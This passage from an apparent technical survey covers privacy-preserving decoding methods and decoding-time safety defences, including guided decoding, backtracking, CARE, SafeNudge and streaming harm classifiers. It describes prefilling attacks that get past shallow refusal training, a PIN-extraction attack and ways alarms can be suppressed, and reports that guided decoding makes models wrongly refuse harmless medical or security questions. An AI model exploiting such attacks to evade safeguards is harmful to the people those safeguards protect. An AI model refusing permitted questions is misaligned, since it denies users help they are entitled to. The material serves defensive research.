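Basic composition gives the better bound on privacy loss for very short answers. For longer answers, tighter accounting slows the growth of the bound but doesn't stop it. Tokens also add up across answers, so five answers of 200 tokens about the same patient file count as 1,000 tokens. A guarantee for a single answer therefore provides little assurance about a service that anyone can keep querying.

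### DP-Fusion

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, apply differential privacy to sensitive words in the context. A tagger first marks these words and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and identification numbers. For each new token, the model then runs once with all the sensitive words replaced by placeholders and once more for each group, with only that group visible. This gives a public distribution $p_{\text{pub}}$ and a private distribution $p_i$ for each group, which the software mixes:

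$$\bar p_i=\lambda_i\,p_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,p_{\text{pub}}$$

For each group, the method chooses the largest $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 that keeps the Rényi divergence between the group's mixture and the public distribution below a set limit. It then averages the mixtures and samples a token. Because the limit applies before sampling, a service can release each token immediately.

Suppose the model is summarising a medical file with only one sensitive group. It gives "epilepsy" a 1% probability as the next token when the diagnosis is hidden and 90% when it is visible. If the relative probabilities of all other tokens stay the same, the strictest and loosest limits in the main experiment have the following effect.

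| Distribution | Probability of "epilepsy" |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis hidden | 1% |
| DP-Fusion, limit of 0.01 | 2.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit of 0.10 | 4.2% |
| Diagnosis visible | 90% |

The word can still appear, but it could also appear if the model had never seen the diagnosis, so seeing it in one answer is only weak evidence about the patient.

Thareja and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to paraphrase 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. To test privacy, they gave an attacker the paraphrase, the rest of the original document and five candidates for the missing words. One of their attacks compares how well each candidate explains the paraphrase, much like the attack on the PIN. The table shows its success rate, with 20% expected by chance. They calculated perplexity on the original document, and lower is better.

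| Method | Perplexity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrase of the original | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase with sensitive words removed | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, limit of 0.01 | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit of 0.10 | 1.43 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier private method | 8.44 | 28.7% |

DP-Fusion produced much better text than DP-Prompt at a similar level of measured privacy. Its advantage over removing the sensitive words was small. A language model judge preferred DP-Fusion's paraphrases in 45% of comparisons at the strict limit and 56% at the loose one. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more sensitive words, where removal destroys more of the content.

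The formal guarantee is weak. The reported $\varepsilon$ values range from 16 to 66, and even 16 allows a probability ratio of almost nine million. Part of this comes from the accounting, because with $\alpha$ fixed at 2 and $\delta$ at 0.001, the conversion alone adds 6.9 to $\varepsilon$ before any text is generated. The attack results are better evidence of privacy here than the guarantee, although a stronger attack might be more successful.

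For each token, the method runs the model once per group and once for the public version, which makes nine runs for the eight groups in these documents. These can run in parallel, so the delay stays close to that of a single run, but the provider still pays for all nine. The guarantee covers only words that the tagger finds. The experiment used human labels, whereas a standard tagger missed 3.9% of the sensitive words.

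### PMixED and InvisibleInk

PMixED, a method by Flemings and colleagues, protects training data. They divided a collection of texts into 80 subsets and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. For each token, the software randomly selects a few of these models, mixes each one's distribution with that of the original GPT-2, and samples from the average of the results. The privacy guarantee applies to each subset as a whole, so it covers all of a person's texts together if they are in the same subset.

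Each model has a 3% chance of being selected, so on average 2.4 of the 80 contribute to a token. About 9% of the time none is selected, and the token comes from the original GPT-2 alone. This random selection strengthens the guarantee because an attacker cannot tell whether a particular subset had any influence.

With an $\varepsilon$ of 8, PMixED had a perplexity of 31.95 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 38.63 for the original GPT-2 and 25.11 for a model fine-tuned without privacy protection, so it kept about half the benefit of fine-tuning. However, that $\varepsilon$ covers only 1,024 tokens, or about five answers of 200 tokens. Planning for 8,192 tokens instead raised perplexity by 1.6 points. Once the planned number of tokens has been generated, the service has to stop using the private models or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

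The proof also requires the service to sample from the full distribution. Greedy decoding and top-k or top-p sampling could leak more, because a small change in the private data may change which tokens are permitted. PMixED also doesn't protect the original GPT-2's training data, so if GPT-2 memorised a phone number before the fine-tuning, PMixED can still produce it.

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, protect individual documents in the context. Their method writes new text that resembles a set of private documents, such as hospital discharge summaries. For each token, the model runs once without any private document and once with each of $B$ documents. The software measures how much each document changes the public logits $z_{\text{pub}}$, cuts off changes larger than $C$ in either direction, and averages them:

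$$\bar z=z_{\text{pub}}+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}_C(z_i-z_{\text{pub}})$$

One document can therefore move a logit by at most $C/B$. For a text of 500 tokens with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that maximum is about 0.07 at a temperature of 1, so a single summary can change the odds between two tokens by only about 16%. Many summaries together can still make a word much more likely, but an unusual detail from one patient has little effect. A patient with several summaries in the set has weaker protection.

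InvisibleInk also makes a form of top-k sampling safe. It chooses candidate tokens using only the public logits, with a margin wide enough to include any token that a private document could bring into the top k.

Vinod and colleagues tested the method on real discharge summaries with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles real ones, with a maximum score of 100%.

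| Private summaries per text | Model runs per token | MAUVE at $\varepsilon=1$ | MAUVE at $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 7 | 8 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| 31 | 32 | 69.2% | 75.0% |

The private summaries improved quality at the weaker privacy level but made little or no difference at the stricter one. At the weaker level, InvisibleInk needed about an eighth of the computation that the best earlier method used to produce similar text. A later version of PMixED, from *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), did poorly in the same comparison, sometimes using up its privacy budget after only ten tokens.

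Each summary in this experiment contributed to only one generated text. An assistant that answers many questions about the same patient would reuse the summary, and the privacy loss would accumulate with every answer.

### Hiding a record without hiding its content

PAC-private generation tries to use less of the privacy budget on each token. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) starts from the observation that a token reveals nothing about a particular record if the model would have written the same token without that record.

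One method creates 128 overlapping subsets of a private collection, with each record in exactly half of them, and trains a version of GPT-2 on each subset. The service secretly chooses one version at random and keeps it for the whole interaction. For each token, the original GPT-2 supplies 200 candidates and all 128 versions vote. If they all agree, the service releases that token. If they disagree, it adds noise to the chosen version's vote and releases the highest-scoring token among those that received votes. It adds more noise when the versions disagree more.

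With greedy voting, all 128 versions agreed on 83% of tokens. The guarantee limits the mutual information between the secret choice and the output, which measures how much an attacker can learn about one from the other. If the limit is $b$ per token, the chance of correctly guessing whether a given record was in the chosen subset after $T$ tokens is at most

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{bT}{2}}$$

For $b=2^{-32}$ and a million tokens, this is 51.08%, barely better than a coin toss. At this setting, the system predicted the next token correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the original GPT-2 and 43.9% for a version trained on all the private data. Running all 128 versions took about five times as long as running one.

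When both methods were held to the same limit on an attacker's success, PMixED kept at most 56% of its accuracy gain from private data over 100 tokens and no more than 3% over a million, while PAC-private generation kept 98% at every length. But PAC-private generation has a weaker guarantee, because it assumes that the service chose the subset at random, whereas differential privacy holds for every possible dataset. The small private collection also limited PMixED to 32 subsets instead of its usual 80.

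Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani then tested whether this protection would keep a memorised secret out of the text, using artificial secrets, called canaries, planted in the data. The models did not memorise the canaries on their own, even when one appeared 64 times, so the researchers forced every version whose subset contained a canary to vote for it.

Without noise, the service released the canary's token almost every time if the chosen version had seen the canary, and almost never otherwise. With $b=2^{-16}$, it released the token in 48.9% to 51.3% of trials when the chosen version had seen the canary and in 50.6% to 51.2% when it had not. An attacker could no longer tell whether the record had been used, but the service still released the secret token about half the time.

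Half the versions voted for the canary, so it remained an option even when the chosen version had never seen it, and the noise made the choice something like a coin toss. If the output includes someone's phone number, it is little comfort to them that nobody can tell which version supplied it. Each trial tested only one token, so a number that takes several tokens might appear in full less often. Canaries made of unusual tokens never appeared, because the original GPT-2 did not include them among its 200 candidates.

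Differential privacy gives more protection against this problem if the secret occurs only in the protected data. It limits how much that data can change the probability of any output. If a random ten-digit number would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of appearing without the data, even an $\varepsilon$ of 10 keeps its probability with the data below about 1 in 450,000, plus $\delta$. This protection disappears if the number is also on a public web page that the model memorised.

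### Would these methods stop the PIN leak?

None of the papers on these methods reports a test against the PIN attack. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only secrecy instructions, text filters and noise on number tokens. PMixED and PAC-private generation protect training data, so they would not cover a PIN in the prompt. DP-Fusion is the most natural method to try, and its test with five possible secrets is the closest existing evidence. But choosing among five options for a name or date in a paraphrase is very different from searching 10,000 PINs using 20 lists of numbers.

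The formal limit makes it possible to estimate what a defence would need. If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, differential privacy limits the attacker's chance of finding the right one to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{10{,}000}+\delta$$

This limit reaches 100% when $\varepsilon$ is about 9.2, so the values of $\varepsilon$ reported for DP-Fusion, 16 and above, give no guarantee for a four-digit PIN. They could still protect a long random key, because there are far more possible keys than PINs.

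Qwen3 writes each digit as a separate token, so a list of ten numbers takes about 50 tokens and 20 lists take about 1,000. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 per token, the total under tighter accounting is 9.6, slightly too high to rule out complete success. At 0.025 per token, the total falls to about 4.5 and the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.9%, compared with the 48% that Bhardwaj and colleagues achieved. Generating another thousand tokens would raise the total and weaken this guarantee.

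Such a strict limit should do little harm when the model writes a list of random numbers, since it doesn't need the PIN for that. But it would prevent an agent from using the PIN to open an account, because the agent would have to write almost as if it had never seen the PIN. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of any context that produces visible text. A separate program can hold the PIN and enter it when the agent requests access, so the PIN never affects the model's token probabilities.

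## How an answer turns harmful and how decoding can redirect it

A provider can keep a PIN out of the model's context, but it cannot easily remove the knowledge of chemistry or medicine behind a harmful answer, because harmless answers require the same knowledge. Many controls on harmful content are therefore designed to redirect an answer while the model is writing it.

### Harm in one token and harm over many sentences

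Some harm depends on a single token. A slur is offensive as soon as it appears, and a mask can block it like any other listed string. A wrong dose is harder to block. If an answer says "take 50 mg" where the correct dose is 5 mg, the harmful token is "50", which is correct in many other sentences. If the model leaves "not" out of "do not take this with alcohol", the answer contains no harmful token.

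Other harm builds up over several sentences. In instructions for a weapon, a list of materials and a heating step may look like ordinary chemistry until a later sentence connects them. The gradual buildup gives a control more time to act, but no single token marks the point where the answer becomes dangerous.

Whether an answer will be harmful is often clear early. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, found that their classifier began to flag harmful answers within the first 5 to 20 tokens. However, the experiment forced these answers to begin by agreeing to a dangerous request. Most research on redirecting answers also uses dangerous requests, so it provides little evidence about well-meant answers that contain an error, such as a wrong dose.

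### Why the opening tokens matter

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two open models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

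These openings can themselves prevent most harmful answers. When the researchers forced versions of both models without safety training to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even without safety training, the models had learned that in ordinary text an apology like this is rarely followed by instructions.

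To find where safety training has its effect, Qi and colleagues compared each model's next-token probabilities with and without it, at every position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution after safety training and $Q$ the distribution before it. The divergence is about 2.65 if training raises the probability of a refusal from 5% to 95%, and zero if training changes nothing. In both models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the original would have.

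An attacker therefore only has to get the model past the opening of its answer. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in 42.1% of cases, and those that supplied 40 tokens succeeded in 57.0%. Random sampling can also skip the refusal.

The imbalance comes partly from how models learn. Training changes a model most where it predicts the next token badly, which the loss $-\log p$ measures. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Once the refusal has begun, the next word may have a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives this explanation for the weakness. It also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, because harmful text anywhere in an answer can lead to more. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens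 of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also traces the pattern to how training proceeds.

### Extending safety training deeper into the answer

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial answers that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal, some after as many as 100 tokens. They also included ordinary instructions in the training to keep the model useful. After this training, the attack with five supplied tokens succeeded in 2.8% of cases and the one with 40 tokens in 4.5%. In a general quality test, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

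*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less likely safety training makes each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with the new method. With natural logarithms, this means a typical unsafe token was about 27 times less likely than before safety training with the baseline, and about 8,100 times less likely with the new method.

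Other methods add an explicit safety judgment. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies, so that safety no longer depends on a few refusal words. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply still became more or less safe to match, although training had also made the reply itself more resistant. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) lets the model reassess the request and its own text during generation, with less than 20% overhead.

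*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a way to detect harmful content while a model is generating an answer. Chat software marks the start of every answer with the same few tokens, which safety training has repeatedly linked to refusals. If the software inserts these tokens again in the middle of an answer, the model's internal activity at that point shows whether it treats the text so far as harmful. The paper reports that this method adds negligible computation.

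If the answer is streamed, a refusal in mid-answer still leaves the harmful text before it on the reader's screen.

### Guided decoding

Guided decoding compares the model with a safer one and shifts the next-token probabilities towards the safer one's choices. In SafeDecoding, an influential version from 2024, the adjusted score of a token $x$ is

$$F(x)=P(x)+\alpha\,\bigl(P_{\text{safe}}(x)-P(x)\bigr)$$

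where $P$ is the original model's probability, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability from a copy with extra safety training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The software scores only tokens that rank high in both models, then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

Suppose someone makes a dangerous request and only three tokens can begin the answer.

| First token | Original model | Safer model | α = 0.3 | α = 0.8 |
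|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.435 | 0.16 |
| I (as in "I cannot") | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.480 | 0.78 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.06 |

The same calculation can lead to refusals of legitimate questions. Suppose a nurse asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. The original model gives a refusal a probability of 0.1, but the safer model associates overdoses with self-harm and gives it 0.9. With $\alpha=0.8$, the probability of a refusal is 0.74. A security analyst who asks how an attack works may also be refused.

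Wang, Zhu and Cheng measured this side effect in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) using XSTest, a set of harmless questions about sensitive topics. According to a language-model judge, Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of them without SafeDecoding and 28.4% with it. A search for refusal phrases gave a much larger increase, from 26.8% to 65.6%, which suggests that many answers contained a refusal phrase but still helped.

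Their own method uses a much smaller comparison model, TinyLlama, which they trained to refuse even after a harmful opening. TinyLlama drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. This technique, speculative decoding, normally only speeds up generation, but here the software also tracks how often the drafted tokens pass the check. While the two models mostly agree, it uses weak guidance, with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 for the Llama models. Frequent disagreement suggests that the large model is complying where TinyLlama would refuse, so the software raises $\alpha$ to 0.8 and adds TinyLlama's preferred tokens to the candidates.

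The researchers gave the models the first 20 tokens of harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests and measured how often the attack succeeded. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | GSM8K score, before and after | Time per token, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% → 5.8% | 15.9% → 13.7% | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% → 5.5% | 32.3% → 26.5% | 0.71 |
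| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% → 10.3% | 24.6% → 22.4% | 0.92 |

SafeDecoding had almost no effect on these attacks, because its comparison model had not learned to recover from a harmful opening. With TinyLlama as the comparison model, wrongful refusals on XSTest rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, according to the judge. But Llama-2-13B lost almost a fifth of its GSM8K score, probably because TinyLlama is very weak at mathematics. A comparison model can therefore damage answers that raise no safety issue.

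Two methods also build safety into speculative decoding. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) checks early drafts more strictly than later ones. It reports up to 92.4% fewer successful attacks while keeping 99.8% of the speedup. When under attack, *SafeSpec* (2026) samples several continuations and looks for a safe one.

Contrastive decoding works in the opposite direction, by subtracting the logits of a deliberately unsafe model:

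$$z'=z-\alpha\,z_{\text{unsafe}}$$

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. The formula suggests why. If both models give "the" a logit of 8 and a nonsense token a logit of −8, both tokens end up at 0 when $\alpha=1$, so the nonsense token becomes as likely as "the".

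### Backtracking to an earlier point

*A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes software that compares candidate continuations with known examples of toxic text and rejects those that are too similar. If every candidate fails, the software returns to the previous check and tries again. This lowered the average toxicity score by 29.7% compared with the best earlier method, with little loss of fluency. The software also avoids changing the model's probabilities at every step, which can be slow. The paper reports that an older guided-decoding method took 0.98 seconds to write 50 tokens with a GPT-2 model, compared with 0.12 seconds for ordinary generation.

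A model can also learn when to restart its own answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special reset token after unsafe text. The software discards the answer up to that token, and the model writes a new one. On 1,033 harmful prompts, unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 5.3% to 1.5%, although the paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 6.1%. The model's score on a general conversation test did not fall.

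The trained model reset about half of its answers to these prompts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded text was safe. On average, users waited an extra second for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of the delay and throughput loss while keeping a similar level of safety. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

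However, the one-second delay is a poor estimate of the wait when an answer is streamed, because a reset can come at any point. A service that wants to hide all discarded text has to hold back the entire answer until it is finished.

A full reset also discards pages of correct code when only one comment is offensive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the type of violation and then give the number of tokens to delete. Another language model judged the results during training. The model being trained earned 1 point for a safe answer or a successful correction, and lost 1 point for an uncorrected violation, 0.5 for deleting harmless text and 0.2 for a failed correction.

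These rewards determine how likely a violation must be before the model should delete a passage. If $p$ is the probability that the passage is a violation and corrections always succeed, deleting it earns an average reward of $p-0.5(1-p)$, while keeping it earns $(1-p)-p$. Deletion is better when $p$ exceeds $3/7$, or about 43%, so the model has little incentive to delete every passage that looks slightly suspicious.

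Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with one to nine billion parameters. On harmful requests from the LMSYS chat data, attack success fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. When an attacker inserted harmful material in the middle of an answer, attack success fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. In one model, blocking the command that deletes text raised attack success from 1% to 18%, so most of the benefit came from deletion. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 0.3 points, but none of these tests was designed to count wrongful refusals.

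The service needs a buffer to carry out the deletions. If the buffer holds 40 tokens and the model deletes 60, the reader has already received the first 20 of those. Corrections also take time. An earlier format made the model repeat the bad passage before replacing it, and the new command saves about 73 tokens per correction by comparison, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

### CARE, step by step

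CARE, the system from Hu and colleagues, leaves the decision to a guard, a separate classifier that reads the answer as it develops. In the main experiment, it worked as follows:

1. The model writes into a buffer that holds the latest 40 tokens. The reader sees only the text before them.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the guard reads the request and the whole answer so far, including the buffer.
3. If the guard finds no problem, the model continues and the oldest tokens leave the buffer for the reader's screen.
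4. If the guard finds harmful content, the software deletes all 40 buffered tokens and returns the model to its internal state before it wrote them.
5. The software shows the model the request and its faulty answer, and asks for a brief self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
6. This self-critique fills the empty buffer and becomes part of the answer. The guard keeps checking, and the software can intervene up to five times.

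Hu and colleagues tested CARE with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset for measuring safety and quality. Their quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated an answer above its own. The wait they measured includes the first 40 tokens and every buffer refill.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding for every token | 6.55% | Close to 0 | – |
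| Rollback and an ordinary second attempt | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66 tokens |
| Rollback and contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 58 tokens |
| Rollback and self-critique | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57 tokens |

An ordinary second attempt helped little, probably because the model was still answering the same request from the same point. The self-critique seems to work partly like the refusal openings that Qi and colleagues studied. Using only the fixed opening phrase reduced harmful answers to 6.09%, and using only the instruction to reflect reduced them to 5.79%.

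At 25 tokens per second, a wait of 57 tokens lasts about 2.3 seconds, including 1.6 seconds before the first word appears. Five interventions would add 200 tokens, or 8 seconds, mostly as pauses in the middle of the answer. These figures exclude the guard's computing time.

A larger buffer helped more than extra attempts. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts reduced the rate of harmful answers to about 4.5% but no further. With one attempt and a larger buffer, the rate fell to about 1%, at an average wait of 120 tokens. The largest buffer held 60 tokens, so that wait implies about one rollback per answer. The lower rate may come partly from this more frequent intervention. Answer quality also declined.

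CARE can only delete what the guard detects. With a check every 20 tokens and a buffer of 40, the guard has about two chances to detect a harmful passage before its first words reach the reader. If the guard detects the passage only at the third check, CARE can still stop the rest, but it cannot take back the words already sent.

Because repeated checks also take a lot of computation, Hu and colleagues tried a version that rolls back once and then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the answer without further checks. At full strength, this cut the average wait to 40 tokens and harmful answers to 3.54%, but the quality score fell to 45.41.

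### Warning tokens and hidden corrections

A model that can flag harmful text itself does not need a separate guard. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) adds a special token to the vocabulary and trains the model to produce it when harmful text appears or is about to appear. The training otherwise keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

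The service monitors the token's probability, with an alarm threshold of 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for a Mistral model. If it waited for the model to select such an unlikely token, it would miss most of the warnings.

On harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the models almost always refused or triggered the alarm, even when the attacker supplied the start of the answer or sampled repeatedly. Their scores on general tests stayed close to the originals, and the method adds no computation during generation. The alarm remained reliable in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens.

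An alarm counted as a successful defence even if the model had already written harmful text, so the result depends on the service stopping that text in time. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can ignore the alarm. Attackers with access to a model's internal activity could suppress the alarm in the Mistral model and Phi-3.5, but not in Llama.

With suitable examples in its context, the model also learned to reflect on the text after raising a red flag, and then either redirected its answer or recognised a false alarm.

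SafeNudge, the method from Fonseca and colleagues, instead inserts a sentence hidden from the reader. A small classifier monitors the internal activity that the model produces anyway for each token. When the classifier detects danger, the software adds a sentence apologising for nearly giving an unsafe response and promising a safe one. It then repeats the last few words of the answer so that the visible text continues smoothly.

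The researchers tested SafeNudge on 260 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset, forcing each answer to begin by complying. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with an "uncensored" version that is less likely to refuse.

| Measure, without and with SafeNudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 55.4% → 25.0% | 82.7% → 72.3% |
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 5.4 → 6.6 | 3.6 → 3.8 |
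| Score on ordinary tasks (IFEval) | 61% → 55% | 60% → 56% |
| Increase in time per token | 32% | 28% |

SafeNudge prevented slightly more than half of the unsafe answers that the standard model gave. Fonseca and colleagues call the added delay minimal, although SafeNudge increased the time per token by nearly a third. Their version of an older guided-decoding method tripled the time per token and prevented fewer unsafe answers.

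The hidden sentence affects only what comes after it. In one example, the model had already promised a website that spreads conspiracy theories when SafeNudge intervened. The promise stayed on the screen, but the website the model then described debunked the theories. SafeNudge also inserts only one hidden sentence per answer, so it does not intervene again if the model returns to the harmful request. The weak result for the uncensored version suggests that the method relies on safety training the model already has.

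## Detecting harmful content in an unfinished answer

CARE and SafeNudge can redirect an answer only if something detects the harm in time. A streaming guard is a classifier that checks an answer for harm while the model is still writing it. It classifies the request and the text so far after every token, every few tokens or every sentence, and the software then continues or stops the answer.

Suppose someone asks how to open a locked car without the key, and the answer begins "The first thing you need is". It may continue with "proof that the car is yours, because the locksmith will ask for it", or with a list of tools for stealing cars. No guard can tell these answers apart after six words, because those words are the same in both. Stopping there would block the useful answer too, but waiting may let someone reading the stream see the first tool on the list. A guard that wrongly lets an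 answer continue can still stop it at the next check, whereas a single false alarm ends the answer.

### Whole-answer classifiers on partial text

The easiest way to build a streaming guard is to take a classifier trained on complete answers and run it repeatedly on the unfinished text. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with their own guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, which is trained on labels for individual tokens. Both classifiers in the table started from the same seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B.

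| Training and use | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer training, one check at the end | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Whole-answer training, a check after every token | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, a check after every token | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The whole-answer classifier flagged more than a third of the harmless answers when it judged them token by token, even though the software counted an answer as harmful only after ten alarms.

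Li and colleagues also argue that such classifiers stop harmful answers late, but they did not measure this. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing the same model trained on complete answers only and on both complete and partial answers. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the first alarm came at sentence 8.9 on average when the model was trained on complete answers only, and at sentence 2.6 when partial answers were added. The share of harmful answers caught in the opening sentence rose from 54% to 83%. On the paper's own test data the difference was smaller, with the first alarm at sentence 2.2 against 1.7.

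The two findings are compatible. A classifier that was not trained on unfinished text can either miss harmful content in it or flag harmless content, and the alarm threshold affects which error is more common.

### Labels for partial text

Most safety datasets have one label per answer, but a streaming guard has to learn when the harm begins. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one both start with "The first thing you need is". Giving every token the label of its whole answer would mark those words as harmful in the first answer and harmless in the second. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that ordinary training would then push the guard towards assigning this harmless opening a 50% probability of harm.

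Li and colleagues collected about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers and labelled individual words in the answers. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful, leaving out words such as "of" and "and". The rule is crude, since "email" counts as harmful in a sentence about breaking into someone's email, but it produced a more accurate guard than two more elaborate methods they tried. In the harmful answers to harmful requests, which make up nearly all the harmful answers in the data, only 46% of sentences and 33% of words were labelled harmful, so copying the answer's label to every word would have mislabelled about two-thirds of the words.

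Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is trained on estimates of where each answer becomes unsafe. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, cut each unsafe answer after every token and had several language models continue it. A token became a candidate boundary if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Because models sometimes turn a harmless opening into a harmful answer, another large model judged only the text up to that token. The first token that passed both tests marked the boundary, and every token from that point on received the answer's unsafe label.

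StreamGuard also uses continuations, but it tries to predict harm before it appears. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) sampled four continuations from each of four models at each chosen point, then averaged the sixteen harm scores. If twelve continuations of the sentence about the locked car scored 1 and four scored 0, StreamGuard would learn to give that opening a risk of 0.75. Qwen3Guard's method would label the same opening safe because it contains nothing harmful yet.

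For SentGuard, Yu and colleagues cut conversations at the ends of sentences and labelled each piece as safe, uncertain or unsafe. They took more pieces from around the first unsafe sentence, where training a guard to tell safe text from unsafe text is most important. Their dataset has 62,000 complete and partial conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, kept the whole-answer labels and changed how much each token counts in training. The weight of token $t$ is

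$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the classifier's harm score at that point, averaged over recent tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With the value they used, $\tau=1$, a passage with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful answer, training therefore concentrates on the passage that looks most harmful and mostly ignores the innocent opening. In a harmless answer, it concentrates on the worst false alarm, which is useful because one false alarm is enough to stop the answer.

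### What F1 measures

Most papers on streaming guards report F1, the combination of precision and recall introduced earlier for detectors of personal data. Suppose a guard catches 90 of 100 harmful answers and also flags 30 harmless ones. Its recall is 0.9 and its precision is 90 out of 120, or 0.75, so its F1 is 0.82. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A guard with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.55.

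The Streaming Content Monitor in the table above had a macro F1 of 0.97, which is the average of its F1 scores for recognising harmful answers and harmless ones.

That score depends heavily on the share of test answers that are harmful, which was about 44% in this dataset. If only one answer in 1,000 were harmful, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones, as with the rare private phone numbers earlier. About 4% of the guard's alarms would be correct, and its F1 for harmful answers would fall to about 0.08.

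F1 also does not measure how early an alarm comes. An alarm at the last token of a harmful answer counts as a full success, even if the reader has already seen everything before it.

### How early the guards react

The developers therefore also measured how early the guards raised alarms. The newest guard, *PGuard* (2026), also comes from Alibaba. It uses the internal activations that the protected model already produces as it writes, while the other four guards in the table use a separate model to read the text.

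| Guard | When it checks | Reported result for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Every token | Alarm after 18% of the answer on average |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | Every token | First alarm in the sentence where harm begins in 86% of cases |
| StreamGuard | Every token | Alarm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases |
| SentGuard | Every sentence | 90.5% caught within two sentences |
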